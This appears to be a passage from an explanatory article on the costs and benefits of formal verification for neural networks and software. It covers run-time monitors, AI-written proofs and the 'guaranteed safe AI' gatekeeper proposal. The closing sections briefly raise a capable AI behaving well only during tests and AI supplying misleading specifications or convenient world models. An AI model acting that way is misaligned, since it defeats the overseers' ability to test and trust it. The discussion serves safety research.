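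When a network changes, a verifier can reuse work from the earlier proof. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes IVAN, a tool that starts with the splits that helped on the old network. On average, it was 3.8 times as fast as starting afresh on the ACAS Xu networks and 2.4 times as fast on image classifiers. But the changes tested were small, such as storing the weights in fewer bits. Training on new data usually changes the weights much more, so IVAN would probably save less time in that case.

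Even a 2.4-fold speed-up would save the company in the example only about $200 per version, but it would matter more to a team whose verifier runs for weeks.

### Returns that somebody has measured

A proof could reduce testing, earn credit with a regulator, lower the company's liability or win customers' trust. The evidence for all four is thin, and most of it comes from conventional software.

The developers of Paris Métro line 14 dropped unit tests for the parts they had proved. When Amazon's engineers rewrote the RSA signature code for one of the company's chips, they could optimise more aggressively because they relied on a proof to catch mistakes. The new code was 33% to 94% faster, depending on key length. There don't seem to be comparable figures for a neural network.

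Developers still mostly can't count on a proof to earn regulatory credit, since Collins apparently got its means of compliance for the cruise-level adviser without one, and the EU AI Act gives proofs no special status.

A proof could raise or lower a company's liability. It helps to show that the company took care, but the other side's lawyers can also see from the written property exactly what the company left out, such as the intruder 3,000 feet ahead in the ACAS Xu example. Investors clearly expect buyers to pay for verification. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up &Truth has raised $70 million and its competitor Harmonic $295 million. But both mainly verify conventional software and hardware designs, and investors' forecasts of returns don't measure customers' trust.

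The best-documented benefit of attempting a proof is that its failure can reveal a fault. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how the firm, which develops the Monad blockchain, began trying to prove a rule about account balances from a design document. Within a few weeks, before anyone had written the code, the attempt exposed a bug. Similarly, the most useful result from verifying Airbus's stress networks was that they were unstable at about 45% of the test points.

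### A monitor in place of a proof

The main alternative to proving properties of a network is run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor checks an unverified network as it runs and switches control to a simple backup before anything dangerous happens. ASTM F3269, the aviation standard for run-time assurance, describes how to put safe limits on the behaviour of a function too complex to verify by the usual methods. It was first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and later extended to aircraft in general.

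Consider a drone that must never cross a fence. A network steers it at up to 20 metres per second, and the backup does nothing except brake, at 4 metres per second squared. The monitor checks the distance to the nearest fence every half second. If it checks just too early to intervene, the drone flies on until the next check and only then begins to stop. At speed v, with a time t between checks and a braking rate a, it needs

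v · t + v² / (2a) = 10 + 50 = 60 metres

The monitor therefore has to take over whenever a check finds the fence less than 60 metres away. The team only has to prove that the monitor applies this rule, that the brakes work as stated and that the distance reading is right. None of this depends on the network's weights, so the team can retrain the network every night and keep the proof, and many managers will choose this approach for that reason.

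In the Collins flight demonstration that Cofer describes, an alert about another aircraft triggered both the neural planner and the backup, so the monitor had two plans to compare. The team also tried the system on a moving storm cell.

### Where a monitor fails

This caution restricts where the network can control the drone. In a field 100 metres wide, the drone is never more than 50 metres from a fence. It needs 60 metres, so the network would never be in control. Limiting the drone to 10 metres per second reduces the distance it needs to 17.5 metres. The network can then control the drone in a strip 65 metres wide, but the drone flies more slowly.

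Some systems have no safe fallback. Braking is safe for a drone over an empty field but not for a car in fast traffic or an aircraft just above the runway. A monitor could withhold any vancomycin dose that would exceed the limit, but the patient might then die of the infection.

A monitor also can't react to a fault it can't detect. If a pedestrian detector misses someone, its output looks exactly like the output for an empty road, so a monitor that reads only this output won't trigger the brakes. The monitor needs its own source of information, such as radar. But if the radar can reliably find pedestrians by itself, the manager might reasonably ask whether the network is needed.

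Cofer also lists monitors that flag inputs unlike the training data. These might flag images from the detector's first snowstorm. But they estimate how unfamiliar an image is, so they don't prove that the network is right about familiar images.

A proof is therefore most valuable when the team can write down the property but has no safe fallback action, because a monitor is weakest in that case.

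### Where companies already pay

Blockchain companies are unusually willing to pay for proofs because a bug can let a thief take money directly, nobody can easily reverse the transfer, and the central rules are short. Sonic Labs proved one such rule, that two honest computers never finalise different blocks. Five people spent a total of fourteen person-months on the work, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sonic Turns Consensus Into Math Homework*. At the salary assumed above, that is about $233,000. The proof pays for itself if it lowers the risk of a $100 million theft by a quarter of a percentage point.

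Blockchains are also a natural market for proofs of inference. Many computers repeat every calculation in a blockchain program, so running a large neural network on a blockchain would be extremely expensive, but checking a short proof that someone else ran it is affordable. Much of the expertise in these proofs comes from the blockchain industry. StarkWare, which helped to build FlashProve according to Help Net Security, became known for its blockchain proofs.

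Amazon Web Services sells a different product, Automated Reasoning checks, for chatbots that answer questions about a company's policies. The customer uploads a policy, and a language model turns it into logical rules for the customer to review. When the chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the answer into the same logic, and a solver tests whether it contradicts the rules. For example, if parental leave requires 12 months of service and the chatbot tells someone with 8 months that she qualifies, the solver will find the contradiction.

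Amazon's check is closer to run-time assurance than to a verified model. The solver's step is exact but the translation isn't, and Amazon advertises an accuracy of "up to 99%" for the whole check. The check also needs written rules, which exist for a leave policy but not for most of what people ask chatbots about.

Elsewhere, companies mostly prove properties of the software around a model or of systems that contain no model. Thoughtworks' *Formal verification* cites Amazon's engineers, who used the specification language TLA+ to check how the DynamoDB database copies data and handles failures. Thoughtworks recommends applying such methods to the most critical components instead of the whole system.

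### From 20 person-years to 123 libraries

The usual argument against proving conventional software correct was the price. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At $200,000 per person-year, that is $4 million, or about $460 per line of code. The proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler, as Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes.

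AI has cut this price. According to Inc. Russia, a tool by Chuyue Sun and colleagues verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500. Comparable work had taken three specialists five months, or about $250,000 at the same salary.

The largest demonstration so far came in October 2026. In a project with the company Theorem, described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. It worked in three stages:

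1. Claude started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. It turned each test into a formal statement that no input up to a set size can cause a crash.
2. It wrote a proof of the statement for the compiled code, or found a bug, repaired it and proved the repaired version.
3. The theorem prover Rocq checked each proof, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning.

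The proofs cover all inputs of up to 64 megabytes and total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A typical proof is 600,000 lines long and covers a program of 18,000 machine instructions. The proofs apply only to single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a simulated Linux environment, as РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* explains.

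These proofs cover ordinary code, not what a network has learned. If the bank ran its biased loan model in a memory-safe program, it would still refuse the same woman a loan.

### What cheap proofs change for networks

Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) argues that proofs suit language models because mistakes do little harm, since the checker rejects a bad proof and the model tries again. This is also true of proofs about neural networks, but a language model has less to contribute there. Most of the cost of seL4 came from people working out the arguments, whereas a neural network verifier already finds its proofs automatically and slows down because undecided neurons multiply the cases it must check. A language model could still help by writing a better verifier, as Claude Code did with Vibecheck, or by finding arguments that cover unlimited time.

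The bigger gain is probably in the software around the network. Many of the weak points described in earlier sections are in ordinary programs, such as Murray's 2,000 lines of unverified Python, the C++ checker in FlashProve, and the code that turns an ONNX file into C. Proving such code correct used to take more specialist time than most teams had. An AI agent can now attempt it in days, so teams have less reason to leave it unverified.

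Somebody still has to decide what to prove. Metz makes this point about all software in *Cyber Defence*, and an experiment by Anthropic suggests how much it matters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the program was meant to follow. It found 8 when it wrote informal correctness proofs and had to infer the rule from the code, and all 21 when the researchers gave it the rule.

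The Theorem project largely avoided this problem, because "does not crash" is a sensible requirement for almost any library. The nearest equivalent for a network is local robustness, which is just as easy to write but is usually much weaker evidence that the product is safe. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has already moved to specification and modelling as proofs get cheaper. They work for a company that sells help with both, but the pedestrian detector supports their claim. AI can also draft specifications, but June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4, warn in Inc. Russia that this can give developers a false sense of security.

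Verified software also still needs a testing budget. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified compression program and finding a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime it runs on. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified code. Cryspen accused Symbolic Software of acting in bad faith, but also published a response about the strengths and limits of formal verification.

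### Can advanced AI be provably safe?

Some researchers have the more ambitious goal of using proofs to control the risks from AI systems much more capable than today's. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how actions affect the world; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI's actions meet the specification in that model.

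In one version, a powerful AI proposes a plan with a proof, and a small trusted program called a gatekeeper approves the plan only if the proof is valid. Nobody has to understand the AI's billions of weights, because the proof is about the plan. Supporters think this could work even with an AI that nobody trusts. They think testing can't work with such an AI, because a capable one might behave well only during tests.

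Critics mostly doubt the world model. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs are about symbols, and that the threats people worry about most involve systems too complicated to model accurately. For example, to prove that a machine that makes DNA to order can never produce anything harmful, someone would have to predict what any DNA sequence could do in a human body. Its makers could instead restrict the machine to an approved list of sequences, which ordinary software can enforce, but then scientists couldn't use it to make new ones.

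Suppose a proof limits the chance of disaster to one in a million, provided that its world model is right. If there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, the proof alone can only guarantee a risk of about 1%. Supporters of such proofs can answer that the proof still removes every danger inside the model, and that people can inspect a written model and improve it. This answer works well for a power grid, where engineers already have decent equations. It is much weaker for a general assistant that talks to millions of people, because nobody has a usable model of what those people will do next.

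Since mid-2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the main attempt to build such a system, the Safeguarded AI programme. The programme has become less ambitious about AI safety and more ambitious about software. In its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann explains that frontier AI improved faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from fine-tuning its own models to tools for AI agents that write proofs. The programme also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. It now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

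The change of plan doesn't settle the argument with Dickson. ARIA's decision to give up on early agreement between governments was a judgement about politics, and its researchers are still working on world models. They want these models to represent uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on, and monitors to raise an alarm when observations stop fitting the model. But the first applications will be proofs about conventional software, which has exact semantics and needs no model of human behaviour, so even if they succeed, we will learn little about whether the original idea works.

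Another open question Ammann lists is how much AI can help with this work if people can't fully trust it. A checker can catch a false proof, but people have to check for misleading specifications and world models that conveniently leave something out. The programme ends in late 2027. Its tooling money was fully committed by May 2026, and ARIA expects to support only a few more projects, according to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page.
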